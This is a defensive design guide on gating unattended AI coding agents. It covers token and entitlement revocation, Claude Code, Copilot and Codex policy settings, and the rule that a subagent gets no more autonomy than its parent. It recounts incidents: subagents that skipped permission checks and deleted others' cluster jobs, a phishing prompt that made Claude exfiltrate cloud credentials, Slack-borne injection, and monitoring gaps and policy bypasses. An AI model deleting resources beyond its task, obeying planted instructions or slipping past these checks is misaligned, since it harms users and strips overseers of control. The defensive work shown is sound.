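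OpenID Connect supports this. The agent service can request a sign-in no more than, for example, five minutes old and specify how strong it must be. The resulting token includes the sign-in time and a value for its strength. The agent service has to check both, because the standard allows an identity provider to return an ordinary sign-in when a stronger one was requested. A broker may also respond from its own session without sending Ben back to the identity provider. The company should test for this by requesting an unattended run from a session that is several hours old.

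Anthropic protects its model weights with similar rules, including hardware security keys and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud identities, according to ai.rud.is. Hourly re-authentication wouldn't work for Ben's job, which runs for ten hours while he sleeps. It makes more sense for him to sign in once, at the start, for one named run with a fixed end.

The entitlement should also go in a separate token. Ben's ordinary token passes through many of the tools he uses, and if it carried the entitlement, anyone who stole it from one of them could start an unattended run. The values below are illustrative.

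| | Ordinary token | Autonomy token |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in behind it | Any time in the past 24 hours | In the past five minutes when the run starts, with a hardware key |
| Lifetime | 60 minutes | 10 minutes, renewable until the run's fixed end |
| Where it works | Ben's everyday tools | The agent service only |
| What it allows | Ben's standard developer access | One named run in one container pool |

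A ten-hour run needs 60 of these ten-minute tokens. The agent service should hold whatever credential renews them, outside the container, so that the agent can't renew its own permission. At each renewal the broker can check that Ben still has the entitlement.

Even the strongest sign-in only establishes who is asking. Ana has a hardware key too, but even if she signed in with it ten seconds ago, the agent service should refuse her an unattended run if she has no entitlement. A Level 4 run also needs a record that somebody else approved the task.

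Scheduled jobs are awkward because nobody is there to touch a security key when they run. A reasonable compromise is to require the step-up sign-in when someone creates or changes the schedule, and then let the job run under its own identity. Editing the script that the job runs should require the same sign-in, because an edit can change what the job does.

### How long a withdrawn entitlement keeps working

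Suppose a manager removes Ben from the group at 22:00 because his laptop may be infected, while his agent is still running. Assume a group change takes 40 minutes to reach the broker and tokens carrying the entitlement last 60 minutes. If the agent's token is due for renewal just before 22:40, the broker is still using the old list and issues a new token that works until almost 23:40.

$$40 + 60 = 100 \text{ minutes} \qquad\qquad \frac{100 \times 60}{10} = 600 \text{ actions}$$

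So an agent that acts every ten seconds can take up to 600 actions after Ben has lost the entitlement. The average is 420 actions over 70 minutes, because the renewal could fall at any point in the hour. If one command in 2,000 is seriously harmful, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one in 600 is about 26%. That figure assumes an agent that makes occasional mistakes. If an attacker controls the agent, 600 actions are more than enough to do serious harm.

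The delay depends heavily on the design.

| Arrangement | Longest delay | Actions at one every ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Broker reads groups only at sign-in; session lasts 24 hours | 24 hours | 8,640 |
| Group changes take 40 minutes; token lasts 60 minutes | 100 minutes | 600 |
| Group changes take 40 minutes; token lasts 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 300 |
| Group changes take 40 minutes; service checks the entitlement at every call | 40 minutes | 240 |
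| Administrator removes the entitlement directly; service checks it at every call | Seconds | 0 or 1 |

Shortening the token lifetime helps only up to a point. Cutting it from 60 minutes to ten halves the delay, but cutting it further to one minute still leaves a delay of 41 minutes because the group change has to propagate. Administrators therefore need a way to remove the entitlement directly in the authorization service in an emergency.

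The administrator should also remove Ben from the Okta group. When someone signs in to CNOE's platform, it reads their groups and adds the matching team memberships. If Ben were still in the Okta group, his next sign-in could restore the team membership the administrator had just removed.

### Checking at every call

In the simple design, the agent service accepts the entitlement in the token until the token expires. Alternatively, it can check with the authorization service before each action that Ben still holds the entitlement. A change in the authorization service then takes effect at the next action, even if the token hasn't expired. The same check can enforce the end of a time-limited activation, even in the middle of a job.

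A check at every call can also take the requested action into account. When a token is issued, it may not be known which tool the agent will try to use hours later, but the authorization service can evaluate each call as the agent makes it.

The checks add little time. An agent that acts every ten seconds makes 3,600 checks in a ten-hour run, which add 72 seconds if each takes 20 milliseconds. Forty such agents running at once would produce four checks a second, which a service built for the purpose should be able to handle. The agent service could also cache each result for a minute. That would cut each agent's checks from six a minute to one, but the agent could take up to six more actions after a removal.

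The bigger drawback is reliability, because every agent now depends on the authorization service. If that service is down 0.1% of the time, it is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. During an outage, the agent service has to either stop the agents or let them continue unchecked, which would give an attacker a reason to overload the authorization service. CNOE's web backend refuses to start or resume an agent if it can't confirm that the user is allowed to use it. This seems right for unattended runs, perhaps after retrying for a minute or two so that a brief fault doesn't stop an overnight job.

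These checks cover only the calls that pass through the gateway or the agent service. A coding agent does much of its work by running commands inside its container, and those commands may never reach either one. To cover them, the agent service can check once a minute whether Ben still has the entitlement and stop the container if he doesn't. Stopping the container also ends a long command that is already running, which a check before each action can't do.

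### Groups that are out of date or too broad

The 40-minute delay applies only if the group change arrives. CNOE's platform gets group information in two ways. When a user signs in, it reads the groups in the identity provider's message and updates that user's teams, and it lets the user in even if the update fails. An administrator can also have it fetch the full list of groups from Okta. The platform needs the full list to detect that somebody has left a group if they haven't signed in since. A company that relied on sign-ins alone would give people access quickly, but anyone who left a group could keep their access until they next signed in, or longer if the update failed.

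Even a full synchronisation can leave people in a group after they should have been removed. The platform records whether each membership came from the identity provider or was added manually by an administrator, and automatic updates remove only those that came from the identity provider. This stops the software from undoing deliberate decisions. But if someone manually adds Cleo, the contractor, for one week, she stays until someone remembers to remove her. For the elevated group, it is safer to forbid manual additions or to give each one an expiry date.

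The platform also warns administrators about disruptive removals, such as a large batch or the loss of a team's administrator, and waits for them to accept the risk. This makes sense for ordinary access, because a faulty query that returned an empty list could otherwise lock out a whole department. But removals from the elevated-autonomy group can take effect without confirmation. If the software wrongly removes 40 people from it, they go back to approving commands until somebody fixes the mistake, which is annoying but safe.

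Mapping too broad a group is probably the easier mistake to make. If an administrator maps `engineering` to the entitlement instead of `agent-unattended`, all 400 developers get it instead of 40, even though every component works as designed. Nested groups can also give the entitlement to too many people. If somebody adds the platform team's group to `agent-unattended` because three of its members need the entitlement, the whole team gets it, including anyone who joins later.

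Two convenient settings in CNOE's platform can widen access. When an administrator chooses a default agent, every signed-in user gains permission to use it, so the platform requires the administrator to acknowledge this before it saves the change. When an administrator links a Slack channel to a team and an agent to the channel, every member of the team can call that agent there, including those without an individual grant. CNOE describes this as intentional and displays a notice about it. This is a reasonable way to share an agent that answers questions. For an agent that works unattended, however, it would make team membership an autonomy entitlement, so the agent service should also check the individual user.

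Administrators can catch some of these errors before they cause problems. The platform can show which relationships give a user a particular permission, and it can preview which administrative pages a user or team could open. Whoever changes the mapping for the elevated group should also compare the number of holders before and after, since a large jump, such as from 40 to 400, is easy to notice.

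### When the broker fails

If the broker goes down, nobody can sign in, and the agent service can't obtain new tokens. Agents that already have a token can continue until it expires, since a service can verify the token's signature without contacting the broker. If tokens last ten minutes, any longer outage would end every unattended run. The best argument for a longer lifetime, such as 60 minutes, is that most short outages would pass unnoticed.

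Companies often keep an emergency route for administrators to use when normal access fails. CNOE's platform accepts a short list of email addresses for this, and its documentation advises replacing the list with ordinary group-based access once the group-based access works. Unattended runs shouldn't have an emergency route, because a developer who needs an agent's help during an outage can stay and approve its commands.

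An attacker who takes control of the Keycloak broker is a far more serious problem. Every service in the design accepts tokens signed by Keycloak, so an attacker who can use its signing key can create a token for any user, with any sign-in time and authentication strength. Moving permissions to OpenFGA doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can pose as someone who has the entitlement.

Time-limited activation helps a little. If about four of the 40 eligible developers have the role active at a given moment, the attacker has to find one of those four or activate the role for somebody else. To make activation harder, the authorization service could verify the hardware key directly instead of relying on the broker. It should also do this for administrators who edit the entitlements, or the attacker could pose as one of them.

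The Slack and Webex bots in CNOE's design can obtain tokens on behalf of users, so that an agent called from a chat message acts for the person who wrote it. An attacker who stole a bot's secret could presumably do the same for users who had written nothing, without needing the signing key. The platform can check for one common lapse at installation by trying developers' placeholder secrets and stopping the installation if Keycloak still accepts any of them. The broker should also refuse to issue an autonomy token to a bot, because a token that a bot obtained for Ben doesn't show that he has just signed in.

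### Keys that skip sign-on

An API key is a secret that a program sends with each request instead of signing in. Using one doesn't require touching a hardware key, and removing Ben from a group doesn't affect a key he has already created. Many keys have no expiry date, and even one that lasts 90 days would let an agent acting every ten seconds take 777,600 actions.

Scripts and scheduled jobs often depend on such keys, so banning them is rarely practical. CNOE's platform keeps its GitHub and GitLab keys at the gateway, which adds them only when it forwards a request to the service, so they never pass through a user's browser. But someone who copied a key from the gateway could go straight to GitHub and avoid every check in the sequence. For some services, the platform can instead store each user's own connection, so that a request to Jira can carry the requesting user's token.

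An agent service should treat each key as a principal, with an owner, an expiry date and its own entitlements. A key shouldn't be able to start an unattended run just because its owner is allowed to. When the owner loses that entitlement, the service should disable any key that received it through them.

According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August Risk Report, Anthropic found in April 2026 that a small number of contractors who labelled data for outside vendors had obtained an API key through a security flaw and used it to run Anthropic models that their work didn't require. The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes, and closed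 the route the same day.

ai.rud.is adds that the flaw was in a data collection platform, and that the contractors came in through the vendor's environment instead of Anthropic's production API. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low. Zvi agrees that use for biological weapons is unlikely, and worries more that someone may have used the model's answers to train another model.

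This may be an incident the press covered at the time. On 23 April, Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them worked for a contractor. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said then that it was investigating possible access through a vendor's environment. The month, model and route match, but none of the three accounts of the Risk Report's case mentions a Discord group.

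The contractors misused access to models, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they ran unattended agents, but the timing still matters when designing a way to withdraw access. Mythos Preview was exposed for two weeks, and Anthropic's 90-minute response made up less than half a percent of that time. Responding twice as fast would have barely shortened the exposure, whereas an alert on the first day could have prevented most of it. A company could set up such an alert by recording which models and agent modes each key is for, and notifying someone the first time a key is used to access anything else.

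## Enforcing the entitlement where agents run

Even a correct token can't restrain an agent that never has to present it. If Ben starts Claude Code on his own laptop and turns off the approval prompts, he bypasses the agent service that checks his entitlement. The entitlement has to be enforced on the laptop or at something the agent needs, such as the model it calls or the repository it changes.

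### Where Claude Code gets its policy

Claude Code enforces company policy through managed settings, which administrators set and which take precedence over a developer's own settings file. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes four sources for these settings. The table lists them from highest precedence to lowest, with the two kinds of remote settings on separate rows.

| Source | Who can change it | Whom it covers | When a running session picks up a change |
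|---|---|---|---|
| Remote settings from claude.ai | Owners of the company's Claude organisation | Everyone in the organisation | At an hourly check |
| Remote settings from a gateway the company runs | Whoever administers the gateway | Each identity-provider group can have its own | At an hourly check |
| Device policy (a macOS profile or the machine-level Windows registry) | Device administrators | The devices that receive it | At a check every 30 minutes |
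| Settings file in a system directory | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine | The machines or container images that hold it | When the file changes |
| User-level Windows registry | The user | That user | At a check every 30 minutes |

By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that sets at least one policy key and ignores nearly everything in the others. Suppose a company disables bypass mode in its device profile, and an Owner later uses the claude.ai console to change how long Claude Code keeps old sessions. The console outranks the device profile and now sets a policy key, so Claude Code ignores the profile's lock. Bypass mode becomes available again on every laptop that fetches the console's settings, and Claude Code shows no warning that it skipped the device profile.

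Since version 2.1.242, administrators can avoid this by setting `managedSourcesBehavior` to `merge` in the highest-ranked source. For locks such as the one on bypass mode, Claude Code then applies the strictest value that any source sets. It also combines lists, including those of pre-approved commands, so Anthropic advises merging only where administrators control every lower-ranked source.

A session can also start before its policy arrives. With remote settings from claude.ai, Claude Code normally applies its saved copy at startup and fetches a new one in the background. If the machine has never fetched the settings, Claude Code may open the session while the first fetch is still running. If that fetch fails, the session usually continues without the remote policy, though Anthropic can require some organisations' settings before a session starts. Disposable containers have this problem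 more often than laptops because they start without a saved copy every time. Setting `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` in the container image makes Claude Code exit if it can't fetch the policy. Developers then can't start those sessions when Anthropic's service is unreachable, but that seems acceptable for unattended runs.

Only an Owner or Primary Owner can edit the claude.ai settings. An audit log records the account and device behind each change, with references to the old and new values. The console checks each edit for errors, but an Owner can save despite a warning. When a value is invalid, Claude Code repairs what it can, then drops any top-level key that still fails. The lock on bypass mode is inside the `permissions` key, so an invalid value there could remove both the lock and the company's deny rules. Claude Code applies a stricter fallback for a few keys, but Anthropic doesn't list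 the bypass lock among them.

A session receives the remote settings of the organisation that owns its credential, so a developer who signs in with a personal account doesn't get the employer's policy. Administrators can use `forceLoginOrgUUID` to restrict sign-in to the company's organisation, and `forceLoginMethod` to fix the sign-in method. These keys belong on the device as well as in the console, because the console's copy reaches only people who have already signed in to the right organisation. Anthropic recommends setting them in both places until every client runs version 2.1.299 or later.

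An invalid organisation ID blocks every login until somebody corrects it, so people notice the error within minutes, whereas a missing bypass lock could go unnoticed for months.

### Two policies that differ by one permission

The policy below, a sample from Anthropic, suits standard developers. A company could deliver it in a device profile or a settings file.

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(./.env)", "Read(./secrets/**)"],
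    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  },
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true
}
```

The `deny` list stops Claude Code from reading two places where projects often keep passwords. The next line disables bypass mode. The last line makes Claude Code ignore permission rules that developers wrote themselves, because broad allow rules could otherwise remove most of the prompts that bypass mode skips. Developers will see more prompts in Manual mode, so the company should add allow rules for safe commands that people run often.

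This policy leaves auto mode available, which suits a company that treats auto mode as standard for attended work. A company that prefers Manual mode also needs to set `disableAutoMode` in the `permissions` block.

The elevated group could use this policy, stored in the image for its test containers:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(./.env)", "Read(./secrets/**)"]
  },
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true,
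  "forceRemoteSettingsRefresh": true,
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "network": {
      "allowManagedDomainsOnly": true,
      "allowedDomains": ["git.example.com"]
    }
  }
}
```

Ben can use bypass mode here because the file omits the line that disables it. The file also adds a short list of network destinations, which the container's own firewall should enforce too.

When an entitlement is expressed as a line missing from the policy, a user whose laptop never received any policy has the same permission as the elevated group, but without the network limits. To find every elevated machine, a company therefore has to search for machines that run Claude Code with no managed source, as well as those with the elevated policy.

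### Making the policy depend on the person and the machine

As of late November 2026, the claude.ai console applied its settings to every user in an organisation, and Anthropic described per-group configuration as not yet supported. A company therefore has to use something other than the console to give these two policies to different groups.

One option is to use device management software to send the standard policy to one group of laptops and an elevated policy to another. This is simple if the company already manages its devices, but the permission is tied to the laptop. If Ana borrows a laptop from the elevated group, she can use bypass mode on it.

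Separate machines work better for unattended runs. Every laptop gets the standard policy, and only the test containers get the elevated one. The agent service checks a developer's entitlement before it starts a container, so the settings file doesn't have to identify the user. The company must not set the bypass lock in the claude.ai console, because the remote settings would also block bypass mode inside the containers.

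Claude apps gateway, which a company runs itself, can tie the policy to the person by delivering managed settings according to the user's group in the identity provider. Everyone except members of `agent-unattended` could receive the bypass lock. Used alone, this would also give Ben bypass mode on his laptop, because the gateway's settings take precedence over the device profile. He could then start a Level 4 run while holding only a standing Level 3 entitlement.

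Merging the sources solves this. The gateway sets the lock for everyone outside the elevated group, the device profile sets it on every laptop, and the container image doesn't set it. Since the strictest value applies, bypass mode is available only where no source disables it:

$$\text{bypass available} \iff \text{eligible}(u) \wedge \text{container}(m)$$

| | Laptop | Test container |
|---|---|---|
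| Ana, not in the elevated group | Blocked | Blocked |
| Ben, in the elevated group | Blocked | Available |

This reproduces two of the conditions in the attribute-based rule for Level 3 without requiring a new authorization service. It works only if the session in the container signs in to the gateway with an identity in Ben's group. The company should test all four cells, because leaving out the `merge` setting would change the result for Ben's laptop.

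Managed settings are a slow way to withdraw permission from an agent that is already running. If a group change takes 40 minutes to reach the gateway and Claude Code checks hourly, the old policy can stay in force for 100 minutes, the same delay as with an hour-long token. A gateway client won't start if it can't reach the gateway, but a running session continues if a later hourly check fails. The agent service should stop an unattended run by ending its container.

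Agent sessions don't all read settings from the same sources. A cloud session on Anthropic's machines can't read a device profile, so it needs remote settings. Cowork sessions don't fetch settings from the claude.ai console, and those that run on the user's computer normally read the device policy instead. A nightly job that authenticates with a key from the Claude Console, Anthropic's separate platform for API customers, gets the settings of the organisation that created the key, not those of the company's claude.ai organisation. Administrators need to list where their agents run before they can tell which sources they need.

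### Copilot and Codex

GitHub's control, introduced in June 2026, uses a key with the same name. An enterprise administrator sets `disableBypassPermissionsMode` to `disable` in a settings file in the company's `.github-private` repository. Copilot's command-line tool and VS Code then fetch the file for everyone whose Copilot Business or Copilot Enterprise licence comes from that enterprise account. VS Code supports the policy from version 1.122.

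GitHub called it the first governance capability in these settings and described no way to vary it by group. A company that disables bypass mode this way should assume the elevated group has lost it too, and give that group another tool or separate licences for unattended work. Because the policy is kept in a repository, the commit history records each change. But anyone who can merge to `.github-private` can change the policy, so developers who hold the elevated role shouldn't be able to merge there alone.

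In OpenAI's Codex, as OpenAI documented it around the start of 2026, an administrator writes a requirements file that lists the approval policies and sandbox modes users may choose. To keep standard developers out of Full Access, the administrator leaves the settings that enable it off those lists.

If OpenAI introduced a new approval policy with fewer prompts, a list of allowed policies would block it by default. A lock that disables one named mode doesn't block new ones, so administrators of Claude Code and Copilot have to check each release. A list is less convenient because it also blocks safer new modes until somebody adds them, but it is the better default for elevated autonomy.

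### What still holds when the user controls the machine

All these settings rely on the agent tool to enforce them. Anthropic describes its remote settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary", and adds that users of unmanaged devices can bypass them without administrator rights. On a managed device, the operating system can protect the policy from ordinary users. A developer with administrator rights can still edit it, but device management software can periodically restore it.

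Managed settings also apply only to Claude Code. They have no effect on another agent tool Ben opens, or on a short program he writes to call a model directly.

A company can also enforce limits at the model service or at the target resource. The agent calls the model service for each decision about what to do next, and a gateway in front of the service can check every request. The target resource is the repository, database or cluster that the agent's action would change.

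| Where the check happens | What it can see | If the user controls the machine | If the user switches tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tool | The permission mode and every approval | Fails | Fails |
| Gateway or model service | Who is calling, which model, and the text of each request | Holds for the models the company pays for | Holds if the other tool must use the same service |
| Target resource | The credential and the requested operation | Holds | Holds |

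The agent tool can best detect how autonomously an agent is running, but its controls are the easiest for a determined user to bypass. A repository can refuse a push to the main branch whatever software sent it, but it can't detect whether a person approved the push. A gateway falls between the two. It can refuse to serve anyone outside a group, and Claude apps gateway logs each request with the user's identity from the identity provider. But a gateway generally has to rely on the tool to report its own permission mode, and it doesn't control whether a command runs once the model has proposed it.

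Suppose Ben has administrator rights on his laptop and removes the bypass lock, so his agent can run without prompts. The gateway still logs the agent's requests, but they may look the same as requests from an attended session. If the laptop holds credentials that can deploy to production, none of the controls described so far prevents a bad deployment. If the deployment system accepts only jobs that a second person has approved, the agent can't deploy on its own, even when it runs without prompts.

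Client-side settings are still useful. Most developers who use bypass mode are presumably trying to save time and would not tamper with a company policy, so a lock in the agent tool will usually stop them. It also catches old scripts and mistaken launches. The company should use the agent tool to control autonomy among cooperative users, and the target resource to protect whatever it can't risk losing to anyone else.

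### The agent that deleted the jobs

An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start subagents without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs that people and programs had submitted to the cluster. Zvi and ai.rud.is both describe the accident, drawing on section 5.2.5 of Anthropic's August Risk Report.

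The company wasn't logging this employee's use of AI, and its automated monitoring covered neither that use nor the subagents. Anthropic discovered the subagents because of the missing jobs.

Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. That is plausible, since cleaning up after a task is normal for an agent, and a slightly wrong filter could match other people's jobs. But ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company can see what disappeared, but not what the subagent was trying to do or whether it had noticed that the jobs weren't its own. Neither account gives the date, the model, the number of jobs or the permission mode of the main agent. The missing logs also make it hard to rule out earlier runs that skipped the same checks without breaking anything.

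Since then, Anthropic has added blocking controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented the subagents from skipping permission checks. According to the report, as quoted by Zvi, Anthropic's monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage" on clusters with very sensitive resources.

More monitoring would have helped with the investigation, but it probably wouldn't have saved the jobs, because Anthropic's offline monitors review activity after it has happened. Their coverage also varies. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor covers all the extended-thinking output from the most common agent tools, while another samples 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. A single destructive action in that traffic has a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled.

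A managed lock on the cluster is a more direct remedy. If the machines where the subagents started had blocked bypass mode, the old instruction would have had no effect, though nobody had remembered to delete it. A lock on the employee's laptop would not have helped if the subagents ran on the cluster. That is a good reason to install the policy wherever agents can start, including build servers and clusters that no developer sits in front of.

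### Controls on internal inference

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it was building controls on its internal inference to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations. Inference means running a trained model to get its output, so the controls sit at the model service, which every agent has to call regardless of how its owner has configured it.

The mitigations include those on Anthropic's most autonomous internal agents, which run in a sandbox or under auto mode's classifier. The company had also extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of agents running on its frontier models. It didn't explain how the new controls would work or when they would be ready. The announcement covers only accidental misuse by employees.

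To implement such a control, the agent service could issue a signed record of the session's permission mode, sandbox and logging when each session starts. The agent would send this record with every request to the model service, which would refuse requests from sensitive clusters if the record were missing or invalid. A subagent launched from an old script would have no record, so it would get no output from the model and could do nothing. This would stop the subagent before its first action, whereas offline monitoring would review its actions only after it had finished.

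This design depends on who signs the record. If the agent tool on Ben's laptop can sign it, a user who controls the laptop can claim a sandbox that doesn't exist. A service outside the laptop can sign for containers it started, which is another reason to run unattended agents in a managed pool.

Anthropic can do this more easily than most companies because it operates its own models. A customer that places a gateway between its agents and the vendor also has to keep the vendor's keys at the gateway and block direct connections from the company network to model providers. Anthropic offers a network-level restriction on which Claude organisations people can use, which prevents some ways of bypassing the gateway.

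### Why a subagent can't have more autonomy than its parent

The deleted-jobs incident shows why an organisation can't decide a session's autonomy by looking only at the agent that a person started. Let $A(s)$ be the autonomy that somebody authorised for session $s$, ranked so that Manual mode is lowest and bypass mode is highest. Let $E(s)$ be the highest autonomy that the session can bring about, either in its own work or through any agent it starts, including agents that those agents start. The authorisation works as a limit only if

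$$E(s) \le A(s)$$

If a session in Manual mode can start a subagent in bypass mode, then $E(s)$ is higher than $A(s)$, and the limit has failed. The parent doesn't need to misbehave for this to happen. It only needs an instruction to start the subagent that way. If instead no child ever has more autonomy than its parent, autonomy can't rise at any step down the chain, however long it is, and $E(s)$ equals $A(s)$. So the component that starts a subagent should apply

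$$A(\text{child}) = \min\big(A(\text{requested}),\ A(\text{parent})\big)$$

A subagent gets the autonomy it requests, up to its parent's level. It often needs less than this limit. Clinton describes a principle of least agency, under which an agent gets the narrowest capability that still completes its task. For example, a subagent that only summarises test results does not need the parent's permission to edit files.

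By the same reasoning, a subagent's access should be a subset of its parent's and should end no later than the parent's permission. The time limit matters for background jobs. If Ben has four hours of elevated autonomy from 18:00 and his agent schedules a job for 03:00, the job would start five hours after his permission expired. The scheduler should refuse the job unless Ben gets separate permission for it.

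Numbers matter as well. Ben's overnight agent had a 14% chance of running at least one harmful command in auto mode. If it starts ten subagents that each run 1,800 commands under the same classifier, the subagents' chance is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{0.17}{2000}\right)^{18{,}000} \approx 78\%$$

A run with many subagents is much riskier than a single agent, even if no subagent has more autonomy than its parent. An entitlement should therefore also cap the number of subagents or the total number of actions they may take.

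The rule can block sensible designs. Ana, working in auto mode, might want her agent to hand a long refactoring job to a bypass-mode agent in a container with no credentials. The second agent would have more autonomy but much less access, and could well be safer. The rule prevents her agent from running it as a subagent, but Ana can still start the container as a separate run if she holds the entitlement and signs in again. Her agent may prepare the request but shouldn't be able to approve it.

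Inheritance alone might not have prevented Anthropic's accident. If the main agent was already in bypass mode, its subagents would have inherited both that mode and its lack of logging. Sensitive machines need fixed limits that apply regardless of the main agent's settings. These limits should prevent agents from using bypass mode without specific approval or running without a log.

The parent agent also can't be responsible for applying the rule, because it may misread its instructions or follow ones planted by an attacker. In Claude Code, managed settings help enforce the rule. Sessions that a program starts through Anthropic's Agent SDK load these settings even when the program excludes the user's and project's settings. A host application, such as a code editor, can also pass its own settings to a Claude Code session it starts, but by default Claude Code ignores them when a company policy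 is present. If an administrator allows merging, Claude Code keeps only the host's values that restrict the session. However, the host's pre-approved commands still apply unless the company also sets locks such as `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`.

These settings cap every session on a machine, but they don't compare one session with another. In a test container where bypass mode is available, a Manual-mode agent could start a bypass-mode subagent without breaking the company policy. Enforcing the full rule there requires an agent service that records which session started which.

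### Acceptance checks

An administrator should confirm that the controls work before giving anyone the elevated role. In Claude Code, `/status` shows the managed source in use and, since version 2.1.242, any skipped sources. `claude doctor` lists settings dropped as invalid and, since version 2.1.248, shows whether the remote fetch succeeded.

| Check | How to run it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
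| Policy source | Run `/status` on a laptop and in a test container | Each names the intended source or sources |
| Valid settings | Run `claude doctor` after each policy change | No dropped entries |
| Denial | Request bypass mode as Ana and as Ben, on a laptop and in a container | Only Ben in the container succeeds |
| Refresh | Add the bypass lock while a test session is running | The session loses bypass mode within the documented interval |
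| Missing policy | Start a new container while the settings service is unreachable | Claude Code exits before the agent does any work |
| Subagent inheritance | Have a Manual-mode session request a bypass-mode subagent | The subagent gets no more than Manual mode |
| Background jobs | Schedule a job to start after the parent's permission ends | The scheduler refuses it |
| Logging | Repeat the denial and inheritance checks, then search the logs | Every attempt appears, with the user, the agent and its parent |
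| Failed logging | Disconnect the log collector in a test environment | New elevated runs don't start |

The denial check includes one case that should succeed, Ben's container run. If it fails too, the administrator may have blocked everyone, or the test container may be broken. Either way, the three refusals would be little evidence that the policy separates the two groups.

Claude Code applies most policy changes to running sessions, but Anthropic lists some that take effect only at the next launch. An administrator should test whether the bypass lock affects a session already in bypass mode, and how quickly. If the lock doesn't affect running sessions, the company has to end those in bypass mode itself when it withdraws the entitlement.

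Logging has to cover changes to the policy as well as the agents' actions. Claude Code can run a script called a `ConfigChange` hook when somebody edits a local settings file, including the managed one. The hook doesn't run when remote settings arrive or a device profile changes, and it can't block a change to managed policy. An administrator should therefore make one harmless edit in each source and confirm that the edit is recorded in the hook's output, the claude.ai audit log or the device management system.

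Someone who didn't write the policy should run the checks in a test environment with nothing valuable in it. They should repeat them whenever the company updates the agent tool, adds a managed source or gives agents a new place to run. If a console edit silently displaced the device profile, for example, `/status` would list the profile as skipped, and the denial check would fail on the first laptop.

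## What separation stops when an agent is compromised or misbehaves

The acceptance checks can show that Claude Code refuses bypass mode to Ana and allows it to Ben only in a container, but not what happens when someone deceives Ben, plants instructions in a file his agent reads, or steals his login, or when the agent does more than he asked. A separate autonomy entitlement helps with some of these failures much more than with others.

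The four cases below assume that every control works as designed. They also treat the two parts of the Level 3 entitlement separately: the permission to run an agent without approval, and the requirement that it run in a restricted container. Most of the protection comes from the container requirement.

### A deceived user

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic phished a colleague in an internal exercise. The email looked like an ordinary request to run something and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step told Claude to read the file that holds the user's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

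The repeated trials measure how reliably one prompt works, not how often people fall for such emails. The prompt worked in 24 of 25 trials, which gives a 95% interval from about 80% to nearly 100%, so an attacker with a prompt this effective can expect the agent to comply once somebody has pasted it.

Anthropic's model-level defences use the user's intent as their reference point. When a web page contains a hidden instruction, a classifier can look for a conflict between that instruction and what the user asked for. Here the user had asked for every step, so there was no conflict to find. Anthropic adds that a human contractor would have followed the same script.

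Approval prompts have a similar weakness, since they rely on the person whom the attacker has just persuaded. Anthropic doesn't say which permission mode the employee used. Manual mode would have given employees another chance to notice the command that read the credentials, and some would have stopped there. But the testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, even though nobody had told them beforehand that a colleague needed the commands run.

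File and network limits don't depend on anyone's judgement of the request. Claude can't send credentials from a file it can't read, and if the network blocks unknown addresses, it can't send them there even after reading them. Claude Code's sandbox allows reads by default, so in this attack it would have relied on the network limit alone. Having both limits is better because if each failed independently in one run in 20, both would fail in one run in 400. The failures may not be independent, though, since an administrator who misconfigures one limit may well misconfigure the other.

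The entitlement gives less protection. If the attacker deceives Ana, she can't start the prompt in bypass mode. Ben can, and if he is deceived, he will touch his hardware key because he thinks the job is genuine. His touch proves only that he is present, so the key can't confirm that he has understood the prompt. The container would then protect him, since it holds no cloud credentials and can reach only the company's Git server.

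However, the attacker has no reason to ask for an unattended run. Ben can paste the same prompt into an ordinary session on his laptop, where the credentials are. An organisation therefore needs file and network limits on standard sessions too. The sample policy for standard developers blocked two places inside the project, which would not protect a credentials file in Ben's home directory.

### Hostile text that the agent reads

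After the exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Because those agents could encounter the prompt there, the attack no longer required deceiving an employee. Staff added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

Models have become good at ignoring instructions like these. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. When attackers could adapt and try 100 times, they succeeded 5–6% of the time. The second figure matters more for an agent that reads a public bug tracker, because a stranger can file as many reports as they like.

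A developer without the entitlement can't leave an agent reading those reports unattended. The entitlement also reduces the hours that other developers' agents spend reading them unattended. It makes no difference in an attended session, where the user may approve the injected command or the classifier may miss it.

It also doesn't isolate unattended sessions from attended ones. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction can end up in an agent's memory, an instruction file or the workspace, and load again each time the agent starts. Ben's agent might save such an instruction at 3 p.m., while he is approving its commands, and follow it at midnight in bypass mode. The overnight container should start from a reviewed commit, not from a copy of Ben's working directory.

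Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the simplest, opening a stranger's repository to review it could trigger a command from the repository's settings file. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing such files.

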